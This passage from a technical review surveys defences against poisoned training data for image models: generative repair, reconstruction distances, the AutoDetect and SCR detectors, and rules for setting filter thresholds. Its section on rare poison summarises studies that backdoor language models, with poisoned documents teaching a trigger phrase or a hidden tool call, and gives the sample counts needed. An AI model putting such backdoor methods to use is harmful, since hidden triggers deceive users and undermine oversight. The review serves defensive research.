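Here ∇G(x) is the direction in which energy rises fastest, and Δ sets the step size. On CIFAR-10, Bhat and colleagues used 150 steps.

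They tested both versions against Gradient Matching, which makes the classifier mislabel one chosen image, and Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor. The table gives attack success followed by clean accuracy, and includes JPEG compression as a simple alternative:

| Test | No defence | Diffusion | Energy-based | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gradient Matching | 44%, 94.8% | 0%, 90.9% | 1%, 93.0% | 0%, 90.0% |
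| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 44%, 94.9% | 1.6%, 91.0% | 1.4%, 92.9% | 1.8%, 92.9% |
| CINIC-10, Narcissus | 62%, 86.3% | 4.8%, 79.4% | 7.7%, 82.4% | 19%, 81.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Gradient Matching | 26%, 65.2% | 0%, 50.5% | 2%, 63.3% | 10%, 60.0% |

On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression works nearly as well as the generative models and takes almost no compute. The generative models are more useful on the other datasets, but the diffusion version loses a lot of accuracy there, almost 15 points on Tiny ImageNet compared with 2 for the energy-based version.

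A stronger version of Narcissus, which used disturbances twice as large and poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 (an entire class), succeeded 69% of the time after diffusion repair and 78% of the time after energy-based repair. Alternating between the two models lowered the success rate to 54%.

Bhat and colleagues trained their models on public images that did not overlap with the data they repaired. For CIFAR-10, they used 70,000 ImageNet images, many more than most trusted sets contain. When they trained on less and less similar data, including flowers and faces, attack success stayed low, but the diffusion version lost more accuracy.

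They then trained the models on images poisoned with Narcissus in every class. With the diffusion version, attack success still stayed below 5%, though in the worst case accuracy dropped from 90% to 84%. Against the larger disturbances, attack success after energy-based repair doubled from 9% to 18%. These results are much better than DataElixir's with a poisoned model, perhaps because noise hides a faint Narcissus disturbance more easily than a visible BadNets pattern.

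Bhat and colleagues also measured how far images moved during repair, which bears on whether a filter could discard the poisoned ones. After about 75 diffusion steps, a repaired poisoned image was as close to its clean original as to the poisoned version, and with more steps it was closer to the clean one. Poisoned images should therefore have somewhat larger reconstruction distances than clean ones, which a filter needs to tell them apart. But they don't report how well the distance separates individual images.

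They also found that poisoned images had higher energy on average. Against the larger Narcissus disturbances with 1% poison, repairing only the half of the images with the highest energy held attack success to 5.7% with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 5.2% and 86.2% when the diffusion model repaired every image. Most of the harmful images must have been in the higher-energy half. Energy is therefore useful for deciding which images to repair, but a filter that discarded half the data would lose far too many clean images.

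Repairing an image does not correct its label. If PureGen removed the yellow square from a stop sign labelled "speed limit", the backdoor might be gone, but the classifier would still train on an ordinary stop sign with the wrong label. This problem did not arise in PureGen's tests because the attacks left labels correct.

### A cheaper way to repair: PureVQ-GAN

Bhat and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 in about 70 minutes with the diffusion model and 15 minutes with the energy-based model, using a specialised AI chip. The defence in *PUREVQ-GAN* replaces an image's codes with learned ones. It needs only one pass per image and is more than 50 times faster.

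Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.8% under Gradient Matching, a loss of 2 points, and 94.6% under Narcissus, a loss of 0.3 points. With only 64 learned codes, attack success was already close to zero. Adding more codes mainly improved the images and therefore accuracy, with little gain beyond 512. Accuracy also rose with network size, from about 88% with 5 million parameters to 92% with 50 million. The main results used 300 million parameters, which is large for images 32 pixels wide.

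The comparison with PureGen is somewhat uneven because PureGen's main models were trained on separate images, while PureVQ-GAN was trained on the poisoned dataset itself. Training on that dataset makes it easier to reproduce its clean images accurately, but it also exposes the model to the poison. This did no visible harm when 1% of the images were poisoned. *PUREVQ-GAN* does not report results with more poison or with a small trusted set.

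### What repair does to unusual images

Wang and colleagues prove that adding noise can only make poisoned and clean data more alike. The same is true of any two groups of images, including signs in snow and signs in sunshine. The more noise the defender adds to remove poison, the more of the image the model has to fill in based on its training data. If that data contains no snow, the model may restore a snow-covered sign without the snow.

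Bhat and colleagues describe a mild form of this in the energy-based model, where a repaired picture of a horse looks more like a typical horse and does not exactly reproduce the original animal. This is harmless for most classes, but on a road sign the repair could replace the digit that determines the label.

Repair still preserves more than discarding, which would remove the snow-covered sign. But the benefit is smaller if the repaired image no longer shows snow, because the classifier then gets one more ordinary sign and learns nothing about snow-covered ones. Repairing every image also alters rare ones that a filter would have left unchanged. DataElixir avoids most of these changes by replacing only flagged images that have the target label, though a rare clean image among them may be mislabeled as well as altered.

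None of these papers reports accuracy for rare groups separately. The losses on Tiny ImageNet suggest that repair does more harm when images are more varied. But Bhat and colleagues trained that repair model on a different dataset, Caltech-256, and the mismatch may explain part of the losses. The road-sign team could measure the effect of repair directly by repairing clean winter photographs, training one classifier on the originals and another on the repaired versions, and testing both on real signs in snow.

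## How the distance is measured

Once the generative model has reconstructed an image, the filter has to turn the difference between the original and the reconstruction into a single number. The choice of distance measure can matter as much as the model. In the diffusion tests by Graham and colleagues, pixel error did worse than guessing on one pair of datasets that a perceptual distance separated almost perfectly.

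### Pixel error

Mean squared error compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity To Autoencoders*, looked for defects in woven fabrics and found two weaknesses in such pixel errors. The first is that they are too large around edges. If a reconstruction puts the rim of a stop sign one pixel too far to the left, the error along the rim is large, although nothing is wrong with the photograph. The second is that they are too small when a pattern changes but its brightness stays about the same.

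Bergmann and colleagues used structural similarity (SSIM) instead, which compares small windows p and q from the same place in the two images:

**SSIM(p, q) = (2μₚμ_q + c₁)(2σₚ_q + c₂) / ((μₚ² + μ_q² + c₁)(σₚ² + σ_q² + c₂))**

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σ_pq is the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. Identical windows score 1. Bergmann and colleagues built three pairs of windows, one differing in brightness, one in contrast and one in pattern. The squared error was 0.25 per pixel for all three, but SSIM rated each pair as dissimilar for a different reason. On some textures, detection failed completely with pixel error but was satisfactory with SSIM.

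Faint poison also adds little to pixel error. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a clean-label perturbation of 0.03 per pixel contributes at most 0.0009 to the mean squared error, even if the model removes it completely. Ordinary blur in the reconstruction can easily contribute more.

### Perceptual distance

Perceptual distances compare what an image-recognition network computes from the two images. The best known is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*:

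**d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗₚ(x) − φₗₚ(x′))‖²**

At layer l of the network, φₗₚ(x) is the feature vector at position p, scaled to length 1. The weights wₗ, which multiply the features one by one, come from human judgements of similarity. The formula averages over the Nₗ positions in each layer, then adds the averages for all layers.

Zhang and colleagues showed people a small piece of an image and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. An average person would agree with the others 73.9% of the time. Three standard networks that had not been fitted to these judgements scored between 67% and 69%, compared with 63.2% for squared pixel error and 63.1% for SSIM. Blur accounts for some of the difference, because a blurred image looks very different from the original but has only a small pixel error.

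Agreement with people is not obviously what a defender wants, since clean-label attackers choose changes that people overlook. The distances also rank visible triggers differently. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measured how far several triggers move an image from its clean version. A filter would measure the same distance if its model removed the trigger perfectly and changed nothing else. These are the averages on one dataset:

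| Trigger | Mean squared error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small patch | 0.0025 | 0.015 |
| Blend, a faint pattern over the whole image | 0.0100 | 0.203 |
| WaNet, a slight warping of the image | 0.0005 | 0.014 |

The warping has a fifth of the patch's pixel error but almost the same LPIPS. The blended pattern has 4 times the patch's pixel error and 13 times its LPIPS. So compared with pixel error, LPIPS gives more weight to changes spread across the image than to a small patch. *I2I Backdoor* (2024), a study of attacks on models that restore or enhance images, found the same. Of seven trigger types, the patch had the lowest LPIPS on all four image collections, possibly because LPIPS is less sensitive to small local changes.

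Pixel error and LPIPS fail on different images, so it makes sense to use both. When Graham and colleagues tested the combined score on foreign images, its AUROC was never more than 2 points below that of the better single measure.

### Distance in a classifier's features

A defender can also compare features from a classifier trained for the task, usually from one of its last layers. This distance tends to be small for changes that don't affect the classifier's decision, such as a different background, and can be large for tiny changes that do, such as the perturbation in a feature-collision attack.

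The distance depends on which classifier supplies the features. A classifier trained on the poisoned data learns to respond to the trigger, which makes triggered images stand out. But it also learns the attacker's wrong labels, and for the label-flipping attack that Dey and Islam studied, features from a public model worked far better than features from a classifier trained on the poisoned data.

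*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) found a trade-off between how well a trigger hides from people and how well it blends into a network's internal representations. The BadNets patch is obvious in the image but blends well into the classifier's representations. FTrojan, which alters an image's frequencies, is practically invisible, with a mean squared error below 0.0001, but blends in less well. A filter that measures only pixels and one that measures only features may therefore miss different attacks.

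### How averaging hides a small patch

Mean squared error and LPIPS both average over the whole image, which dilutes the effect of a small trigger. A 25-by-25-pixel patch, for example, covers about 0.6% of a 320-by-320-pixel image.

Suppose the squared error is 0.01 per pixel on clean parts of the image and 0.2 on the patch, which the model cannot draw. The average over the whole image is

**0.006 × 0.2 + 0.994 × 0.01 ≈ 0.011**

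The model reconstructs the patch 20 times as badly as its surroundings, but the patch raises the image's score by only about 12%. Scores of clean photographs differ by much more than that, since a sign against a plain sky is easier to reconstruct than one against leaves.

The filter can score an image by its worst part instead of its average error. Bauer (2026), in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, notes that most detectors add up the errors at all pixels, and that using only the maximum or the largest errors makes the score depend less on the size of the anomaly. But the error at a single pixel is unreliable, because one misplaced edge can make it very large. As a compromise, the filter can average the errors within small areas and use the highest average.

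### AutoDetect: scoring the worst slice

This is how AutoDetect works. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, designed it to find poisoned images in training data for object detectors, models that both locate and classify the objects in a picture. It has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs.
2. Reconstruct each image in the pool, at 320 by 320 pixels, and record the error at every pixel.
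3. Slide a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the image, one pixel at a time, and average the error inside it. Each of the nearly 88,000 positions is a "slice".
4. Use the worst slice as the image's score, and compare it with slice errors from clean images.

In the example above, a slice that exactly covers the patch has an error of 0.2, compared with 0.01 for a clean slice.

The trusted set is needed only for the last step. For MilCivVeh, a collection of 1,456 pictures of military and civilian vehicles, 99 clean images were enough. Training the autoencoder on images from the collection under test did not improve detection, which is an advantage for defenders with little clean data of their own.

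The researchers tested AutoDetect on COCO, MilCivVeh and VOC2007, another set of everyday photographs. They pasted a colourful 25-by-25 patch at 80% opacity at a random place in each test image. *AutoDetect* compares the resulting AUROCs with those of three other methods, PAD, PaDiM and TRACE. PAD looks for regions that do not fit their surroundings. PaDiM compares features from a pretrained network with those of normal images. TRACE checks how a trained detector's output changes when the background changes. The TRACE figures come from the TRACE paper.

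| Dataset | AutoDetect | TRACE | PAD | PaDiM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| MilCivVeh | 0.941 | not tested | 0.902 | 0.538 |
| VOC2007 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.725 | 0.555 |

Three more methods from industrial inspection scored about 0.5 on COCO, no better than guessing. One of them, PatchCore, stores features of normal image regions and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest stored ones. The researchers suspect that the stored set was too small to cover such varied photographs. The comparison is a little unfair to PatchCore and PaDiM, because memory limits restricted PatchCore to 5% of the COCO training images and PaDiM to 10%.

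AutoDetect's main results also come from the most favourable setting, in which the slice is exactly as large as the patch. On COCO, the researchers varied both, with these AUROCs:

| Width of slice | 10-pixel patch | 15-pixel patch | 25-pixel patch | 40-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.617 | 0.803 | 0.860 |
| 15 | 0.508 | 0.831 | 0.853 | 0.927 |
| 25 | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.965 | 0.951 |
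| 40 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.755 | 0.986 |

Patches larger than the slice are still fairly easy to find, because at least one slice lies entirely inside them. Smaller patches get diluted again. A 10-pixel patch fills only 16% of a 25-pixel slice, and AutoDetect does no better than guessing in that case. Shrinking the slice to 10 pixels helps only a little, perhaps because small slices are sensitive to noise. Replacing the average inside each slice with its maximum or a high percentile does not help overall.

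The researchers suggest that patches this small may matter less because they are worse at poisoning a model, but their attack tests on MilCivVeh give little support for this. With 30% of the data poisoned, a 10-pixel patch had a 39% success rate against one of the two detectors, higher than any other patch size. But the detectors also misclassified many clean images, so the wrong labels may have caused more of the errors than the patch did.

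The patch's appearance also affected how easy it was to find. A checkerboard, which is rare in real photographs and full of sharp contrast, was the easiest, and a picture of a banana with a white border was the hardest. An attacker who knows about the filter would choose a patch more like the banana.

The test set contained every image twice, once clean and once with the patch, so half of it was poisoned. On VOC2007, AutoDetect classified 95% of images correctly. If its error rate was the same for clean and poisoned images, only about 16% of the images it flagged in a pool with 1% poison would be poisoned. The researchers did not retrain a detector on the filtered data, so the effect of filtering on attack success is unknown. They expect AutoDetect to do badly against attacks that don't use patches.

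### SCR: the direction of the difference

AutoDetect improves on an average error by using the location of the errors, while SCR, the detector by Yang and colleagues, uses their direction. SCR doesn't use a generative model, but it reconstructs each sample from trusted ones, so it is a useful test of the assumption that poisoned samples reconstruct badly.

Yang and colleagues first train a classifier on the whole pool, poison included, and use it to turn every image into a list of features h. By default they have 30 trusted images per class. For each image in the pool, SCR finds the weighted average of trusted images with the same label that comes closest to it, by minimising

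**‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖²**

where hⱼ are the features of the trusted images, and the weights αⱼ cannot be negative and add up to 1. The second term, whose strength is λ, discourages relying on just a few trusted images. What remains, r = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, is the residual, and its length ‖r‖ is a reconstruction distance in features.

SCR looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share, because a long residual may only mean that the trusted images don't cover some legitimate variation. It models the class's residuals as two groups, one centred on zero and one on an unknown shift u, and estimates u from the data. If u is unusually large compared with the shifts of other classes, SCR scores each image in the class by how far its residual extends in the direction of u and flags the images with high scores.

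A made-up example shows why measuring residuals along a particular direction can reveal a trigger that their overall length does not. Suppose residuals have 1,000 numbers, each varying around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in clean images. Their length is then about 31.6, give or take 0.7. If a trigger adds a shift of length 4, the typical length becomes √(1,000 + 16), or about 31.9, which is well within the normal range. But measured along the shift, clean residuals average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while poisoned ones average 4. The trigger is hard to detect from length because length combines the variation in all 1,000 directions.

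Yang and colleagues tested SCR on twelve backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, four of them clean-label, and on nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They then changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the average true positive rate followed by the false positive rate:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.7%, 1.96% | 99.9%, 0.43% | 99.8%, 0.23% |
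| Scoring by length of residual | 70.2%, 0.72% | 16.0%, 0.02% | 25.5%, 0.03% |
| No screening of classes | 99.8%, 47% | 99.9%, 56% | 99.8%, 63% |
| Class average as reconstruction | 90.5%, 0.58% | 77.5%, 0.01% | 44.4%, 0.04% |
| Nearest trusted image as reconstruction | 18.1%, 0.16% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Scoring by length missed most of the poison on two of the three datasets. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the length-based version also flagged far fewer clean images. A lower cut-off would have caught more poison but produced more false positives, and Yang and colleagues do not report how the two scores compare at the same false positive rate. However, the length-based version still benefited from the class screening, which a filter using distance alone lacks.

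Without the screening, SCR finds a "shared" direction even in clean classes, where it is only a chance pattern, and flags about half of all clean data. SCR flagged nothing in poison-free datasets when the screening was used. But the overall false positive rates understate how much clean data SCR flags in the classes it singles out, because all its false positives fall in those classes. If it singled out only the attacked class, it flagged about a fifth of that class's clean images on CIFAR-10 and more than 40% on the other two datasets.

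Despite these losses, the classifier retrained on the filtered data had an average attack success rate below 1% on all three datasets, compared with 60% to 94% when Yang and colleagues removed equally many images from each class at random. Its overall accuracy was within 0.3 points of what they got by removing exactly the poisoned images, but its accuracy in the attacked class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower.

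SCR assumes that the attacker targets a single class. If an attack targeted many classes, large shifts would be common and none would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave this case to future work. SCR also requires the poisoned samples to shift the features in a common direction. Backdoor samples usually do, because the trigger has to work on many inputs, but an attacker who only wants to lower overall accuracy could use many kinds of poison.

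### Filters that use distance alone

SCR's results do not carry over directly to filters with generative models, because a weighted average of 30 images is a crude reconstruction. A good autoencoder or diffusion model might reproduce more of the clean variation, leaving residuals whose length better indicates poison. The bottom two rows of the table show that the quality of the reconstruction matters. The last row points to a particular risk with small trusted sets, because a diffusion model that has memorised its training images also returns roughly the nearest one.

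Even with a better model, a filter that keeps only the distance d(x, R(x)) discards the difference image, x − R(x), which it has already computed. The road-sign team could average these images over all photographs labelled "speed limit". Errors from leaves and shadows would mostly cancel out, but a yellow square pasted in the same place in every photograph would remain. If the square's position varied, the team would have to align the differences first or compare them in feature space. No one appears to have tested this approach with a generative model trained on a small trusted set.

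Looking for shared differences works only if there are enough poisoned samples to reveal a pattern. A team that also worried about a few isolated poisoned photographs would still need a distance measure.

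## Choosing the threshold

The filter discards an image when its distance exceeds the threshold τ. Lowering τ removes more poison but also more clean data. Defenders seldom have enough known poison to measure how much a given τ would remove, so most rules for choosing τ use trusted samples to estimate how much clean data it would remove.

### Holding back trusted samples

A generative model reconstructs its training images better than new ones, especially if it was trained on only a few hundred. Suppose the road-sign team's model reconstructs 95% of its training photographs with a distance below 0.01, but clean photographs outside the training set typically have a distance of 0.02. A threshold τ of 0.01 would discard most of the clean photographs in the pool. The team should therefore calibrate τ on trusted photographs held out of training.

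Holding back trusted data for calibration is a problem when that data is scarce. If the team holds back 100 of its 300 photographs, the model has only 200 to learn from and reconstructs everything worse. If the team holds back 20, they give very little information about the largest 1% of clean distances, where τ usually has to be set. A model trained on public data, like the autoencoder in *AutoDetect*, avoids this conflict because the team can use all the trusted images for calibration.

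Another solution is leave-one-out scoring, in which the defender scores each trusted sample with a model built from all the others, so every sample serves for both training and calibration. Yang and colleagues do this in SCR, which rebuilds an image's features as a weighted average of trusted images from the same class. To calibrate, they rebuild each trusted image from the other 29 in its class. If they included the image itself, the average could copy it, and the reconstruction error would be almost zero.

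Recomputing a weighted average takes little compute, but leave-one-out scoring with a generative model would mean training 300 models. The team could instead divide its photographs into five groups of 60, train five models on 240 photographs each, and score each group with the model that was not trained on it. A final model trained on all 300 then does the filtering. The threshold will probably be slightly too high, because models trained on 240 photographs reconstruct a little worse than the final one. All photographs of the same physical sign should go into the same group, so that no model scores near copies of images it was trained on.

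### Fitting a normal curve

The simplest rule assumes that clean scores follow a normal distribution and places the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean. De-Pois, the GAN filter from Chen and colleagues, works this way. Low scores are suspicious in De-Pois, so the cut-off lies below the mean. On CIFAR-10 the scores had a mean of −0.5726 and a standard deviation of 0.2109, which gives

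**cut-off = −0.5726 − 1.96 × 0.2109 ≈ −0.9859**

A cut-off 1.96 standard deviations from the mean should flag 2.5% of clean samples, because De-Pois discards samples in only one tail of the normal distribution. Chen and colleagues describe it as a 5% significance level, which would be correct if both tails counted. A one-tailed 5% level would use 1.645 standard deviations and put the cut-off at about −0.92.

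The actual rate on CIFAR-10 seems to have been higher than either figure. If clean samples count as the positives in the published results, De-Pois flagged about 6% of clean images in the clean-label test. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation from the same enlarged trusted set they had used to train the discriminator, which had learned to score those samples highly. But on the house sales, De-Pois flagged only 2% of clean samples, close to the intended rate.

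A normal curve often fits reconstruction distances poorly, because distances can't fall below zero and a few cluttered but harmless images tend to have very large ones. Fitting the curve to the logarithms of the distances may help.

### Taking a percentile

A defender with plenty of clean samples does not need a curve. They can sort the distances of the held-back samples and set τ at, say, the 99th percentile, so that 1% of the distances lie above it.

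In *Training Strategies for Autoencoder-based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020) tested this rule on a simulated power grid. They trained an autoencoder on 26,214 hourly records of normal operation, each with 339 measurements, and set τ using another 8,743. They tested the detector on new normal records and on copies in which an attacker had lowered the reported flow on one power line by 10% and adjusted related readings to match.

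| Percentile | Clean records it should flag | Clean records flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 4% | 7.95% | 96.2% |
| 97 | 3% | 7.12% | 95.6% |
| 98 | 2% | 5.75% | 92.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 3.01% | 91.8% |
| 99.5 | 0.5% | 1.92% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 67.7% |

At every percentile except the last, the filter flagged about two to four times as many clean records as expected. All the rates are multiples of 1/365, so the test may have used only one record per day, but even then chance is an unlikely explanation. A percentile predicts the false positive rate only if the clean records in the pool resemble the calibration samples. The full test set covers exactly one year (8,760 hours), so it may come from a different period than the calibration data, with different patterns of demand.

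In the last row, the threshold is the largest clean error, which was more than eight times the 99th percentile. If the errors had been normally distributed, it would have been less than twice the 99th percentile. One unusual but legitimate record therefore raised the threshold enough to let almost a third of the attacks through.

Wang and colleagues recommend setting the threshold where the cumulative curve of clean errors flattens out, which leaves room for judgement. They chose the 99th percentile here and the 97th in a companion paper on the same kind of grid, *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (Wang, Tindemans and colleagues, 2020). In an example from the companion paper, an attack raised the error from 0.000440 to 0.000753, just above the threshold of 0.000725, so the attack would have gone undetected at a slightly higher percentile.

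### Allowing for very few samples

With 30 clean samples, a defender can't read off the 99th percentile, and estimates of the mean and standard deviation are themselves uncertain. SCR handles this with Student's t distribution, a version of the normal curve with wider tails to allow for small samples. If m trusted samples have mean score s̄ and standard deviation σ̂, the threshold is

**τ = s̄ + t · σ̂ · √(1 + 1/m)**

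The value of t depends on m and on the false positive rate that the defender will accept. It allows for the uncertainty in σ̂, and the square root allows for the uncertainty in s̄. For a 1% limit, the threshold lies this many standard deviations above the mean:

| Clean samples | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 |

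With three samples, the threshold is so high that much of the poison would fall below it. With 30, this effect is small. This agrees with the results of Yang and colleagues, who tested 3 to 50 trusted images per class. The share of poison caught stopped improving at around 30 images, although false positives continued to fall.

The formula still assumes that clean scores are normally distributed, and that trusted and untrusted clean samples are scored in the same way. SCR breaks the second assumption by fitting its scoring direction to the pool, so without class screening it flagged about half of all clean data, despite a nominal limit of 1%. Any filter that adapts its score to the pool could have the same problem.

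### Ranking against clean samples

Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, offers a rule that works for any distribution of distances. The defender compares an image's distance d with those of n held-back clean samples and calculates

**p = (1 + number of calibration distances at least as large as d) / (n + 1)**

The filter discards an image if p is at most α, the false positive rate that the defender will accept. For example, if there are 99 calibration photographs and an image's distance is larger than all but two of theirs, then p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03. The filter would discard that image if α were 5% but keep it if α were 1%.

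The guarantee holds because the distance of a new clean image from the same source as the calibration images is equally likely to rank anywhere among all n + 1 distances. The chance that it is among the k largest is therefore k/(n + 1), so the chance that p is at most α is no more than α.

With n calibration samples, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a defender needs at least 99 samples for a limit of 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the filter could never discard anything at that limit. The calibration samples must also be ones the model wasn't trained on. Leave-one-out distances come from slightly different models and don't have quite the same guarantee.

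The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a defender has only one. With 99 samples and a 1% limit, the rule sets the threshold at the largest calibration distance. About one such set in 20 would produce a false positive rate above 3%. A single poisoned sample among the 99 could also raise the threshold enough to let similar poison through. A larger calibration set helps with both problems.

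The rule doesn't guarantee how much poison the filter will catch. Its limit on the share of clean images discarded is also an average over all clean images, so the filter could stay within the limit while discarding every image of a snow-covered sign.

### Removing a fixed share

A defender can also rank the whole pool and discard a fixed share, such as the most unusual 10%. This requires no calibration samples, and the defender knows in advance how much data the filter will remove.

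Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tried this on 2.3 million images with captions from the web. They studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text. Their filter doesn't reconstruct anything or use a trusted set. It trains CLIP on the poisoned data and looks for images whose internal representations lie in unusually sparse regions. They discarded the top 10%, retrained from scratch and measured how well the new model recognised images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

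| Attack | Share poisoned | Attack success before, after | Clean accuracy before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100%, 0% | 17.0%, 16.2% |
| Patch with correct captions | 0.07% | 95.0%, 0% | 17.1%, 16.7% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7%, 9.6% | 16.7%, 16.1% |
| Slight warping | 0.1% | 83.8%, 0.5% | 16.2%, 16.7% |
| Several triggers and targets | 0.1% | 74.7%, 15.0% | 16.2%, 16.4% |

Removing 1% of the data was enough to stop the patch attack, and removing 5% largely stopped the others. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because much of the discarded data was useless, such as placeholder pictures for images that were no longer available. Results on other tests got somewhat worse. In one attack with three triggers and a single target, simple classifiers trained on CLIP's features averaged 57.3% accuracy across seven datasets before filtering and 54.2% after.

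Discarding a fixed share, such as 10%, works well for a huge, messy collection that can easily spare it. It is less suitable for 10,000 carefully labelled road signs, since the filter would discard 1,000 of them even if no one had attacked. An attacker who knows the rule could also upload 1,000 bizarre but harmless pictures along with the real poison. These decoys would fill the quota, so less unusual poisoned photographs would stay in. A threshold set on trusted data isn't vulnerable to decoys.

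### The trap in taking a maximum

Filters that score an image by its worst part need extra care. *AutoDetect* scores each image by the worst of its (320 − 25 + 1)² = 87,616 overlapping slices. It fits a normal curve to the errors of all slices from clean images and recommends a threshold at or above the curve's 95th percentile.

If 5% of clean slices exceed that limit, an average clean image has about 4,400 slices above it, and one is enough to flag the image. The slices overlap heavily, so they are far from independent. But even among just the 144 slices that fit side by side, treated as independent, the chance that a clean image has none above the limit is 0.95¹⁴⁴, or about 0.06%, so the filter would flag almost every image.

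In the published test, with the limit at 95%, AutoDetect classified 95% of the VOC2007 images correctly. Half of the images were clean, so it flagged at most 10% of the clean ones, even if every mistake was a false positive. The researchers don't report the false positive rate separately or discuss why it was so low. Large errors may be concentrated in a few cluttered photographs, each with thousands of slices above the limit, while most photographs have none. The normal curve may also fit the errors badly and place the limit well above their true 95th percentile. Neither condition is safe to assume for a new dataset.

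To fix this, the defender can calibrate on the same number the filter uses, which is the highest slice score in each image. The defender computes this maximum for each held-back clean image, then sets τ from the maxima using any of the rules above. The 99 clean vehicle images that AutoDetect used for calibration contain more than 8 million slices but provide only 99 maxima, just enough for a conformal limit of 1%.

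The same problem affects filters that combine several tests. If 5% of clean images exceed the limit for pixel error and 5% exceed the limit for perceptual distance, a filter that discards images exceeding either limit may discard up to 10% of clean images.

### When poison is rare

The filter's precision falls as poison becomes rarer. Suppose a pool of 100,000 images contains 100 poisoned ones, and the filter catches 95% of them with a 5% false positive rate. It removes 95 poisoned images and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so less than 2% of the images it removes are poisoned.

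The filter would need a false positive rate of 0.1% to lose no more than 100 clean images. A conformal rule needs at least 999 calibration samples to guarantee that rate, which is more than many defenders have.

When poison is rare, even a detector that ranks examples very well can remove far more clean data than poison. Against the patch attack on CLIP, the detector from Huang and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.9986 and could catch 95% of the poisoned pairs while flagging 0.28% of the clean ones. With about 230 poisoned pairs among 2.3 million, it would remove some 6,400 clean pairs to catch about 220 poisoned ones.

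Poison this rare can still do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training data.

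If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, that model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. A filter with a 5% false positive rate would discard nearly 8 million clean documents to catch fewer than 250 poisoned ones.

The figure of 250 applies to a very simple backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes attempts to make a language model secretly call a tool when it sees a trigger, by poisoning its fine-tuning data. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 50,000 documents were poisoned, 0.01% of the total, but after the full course of training the trigger caused the intended behaviour on less than 1% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each.

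SilentCall supports Souly and colleagues' main finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. A defender should therefore consider how many poisoned examples a filter misses. If an attack needs 250 to get through and the filter catches 95%, the attacker has to submit 5,000. If it catches 99%, the attacker has to submit 25,000. An imperfect filter can therefore still make an attack much harder, unless the attacker can easily produce poison that reconstructs well.

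### Weighing missed poison against lost data

The defender has to decide how many clean samples it is worth losing to catch one more poisoned sample. The power-grid results illustrate how quickly this price rises. Applied to the pool of 100,000 with 100 poisoned samples, they give these figures:

- Lowering the threshold from the largest clean error to the 99.5th percentile catches about 22 more poisoned samples and loses 1,900 clean ones, or fewer than 90 for each.
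- Going on to the 99th percentile catches about two more and loses another 1,100, or 500 for each.
- Going from the 97th to the 96th catches half a sample more on average and loses 800, or about 1,500 for each.

The defender should stop removing samples once catching the next poisoned one would do more harm, through lost clean data, than leaving it in. For the road-sign team, losing 500 of its many ordinary stop-sign images may be acceptable if it prevents a backdoor that makes cars ignore stop signs, but losing 500 winter photographs could be worse than missing one poisoned image.

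The value of catching one more poisoned sample also depends on how many remain. If an attack needs 250 samples to work, reducing the number left from 300 to 200 may stop it, while reducing it from 20 to 10 achieves little. Defenders don't know how many samples the attacker has planted or needs, so it makes sense for them to test the finished filter by adding their own poisoned samples to the pool, filtering, retraining and measuring attack success. Huang and colleagues found the 1% and 5% figures similarly, by retraining after removing different shares of the data.

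### Reviewing images by hand

A defender can have someone check the flagged images instead of deleting them automatically. In the example above, the filter flags 5,090 out of 100,000 images. At ten seconds each, one person could check them in about 14 hours.

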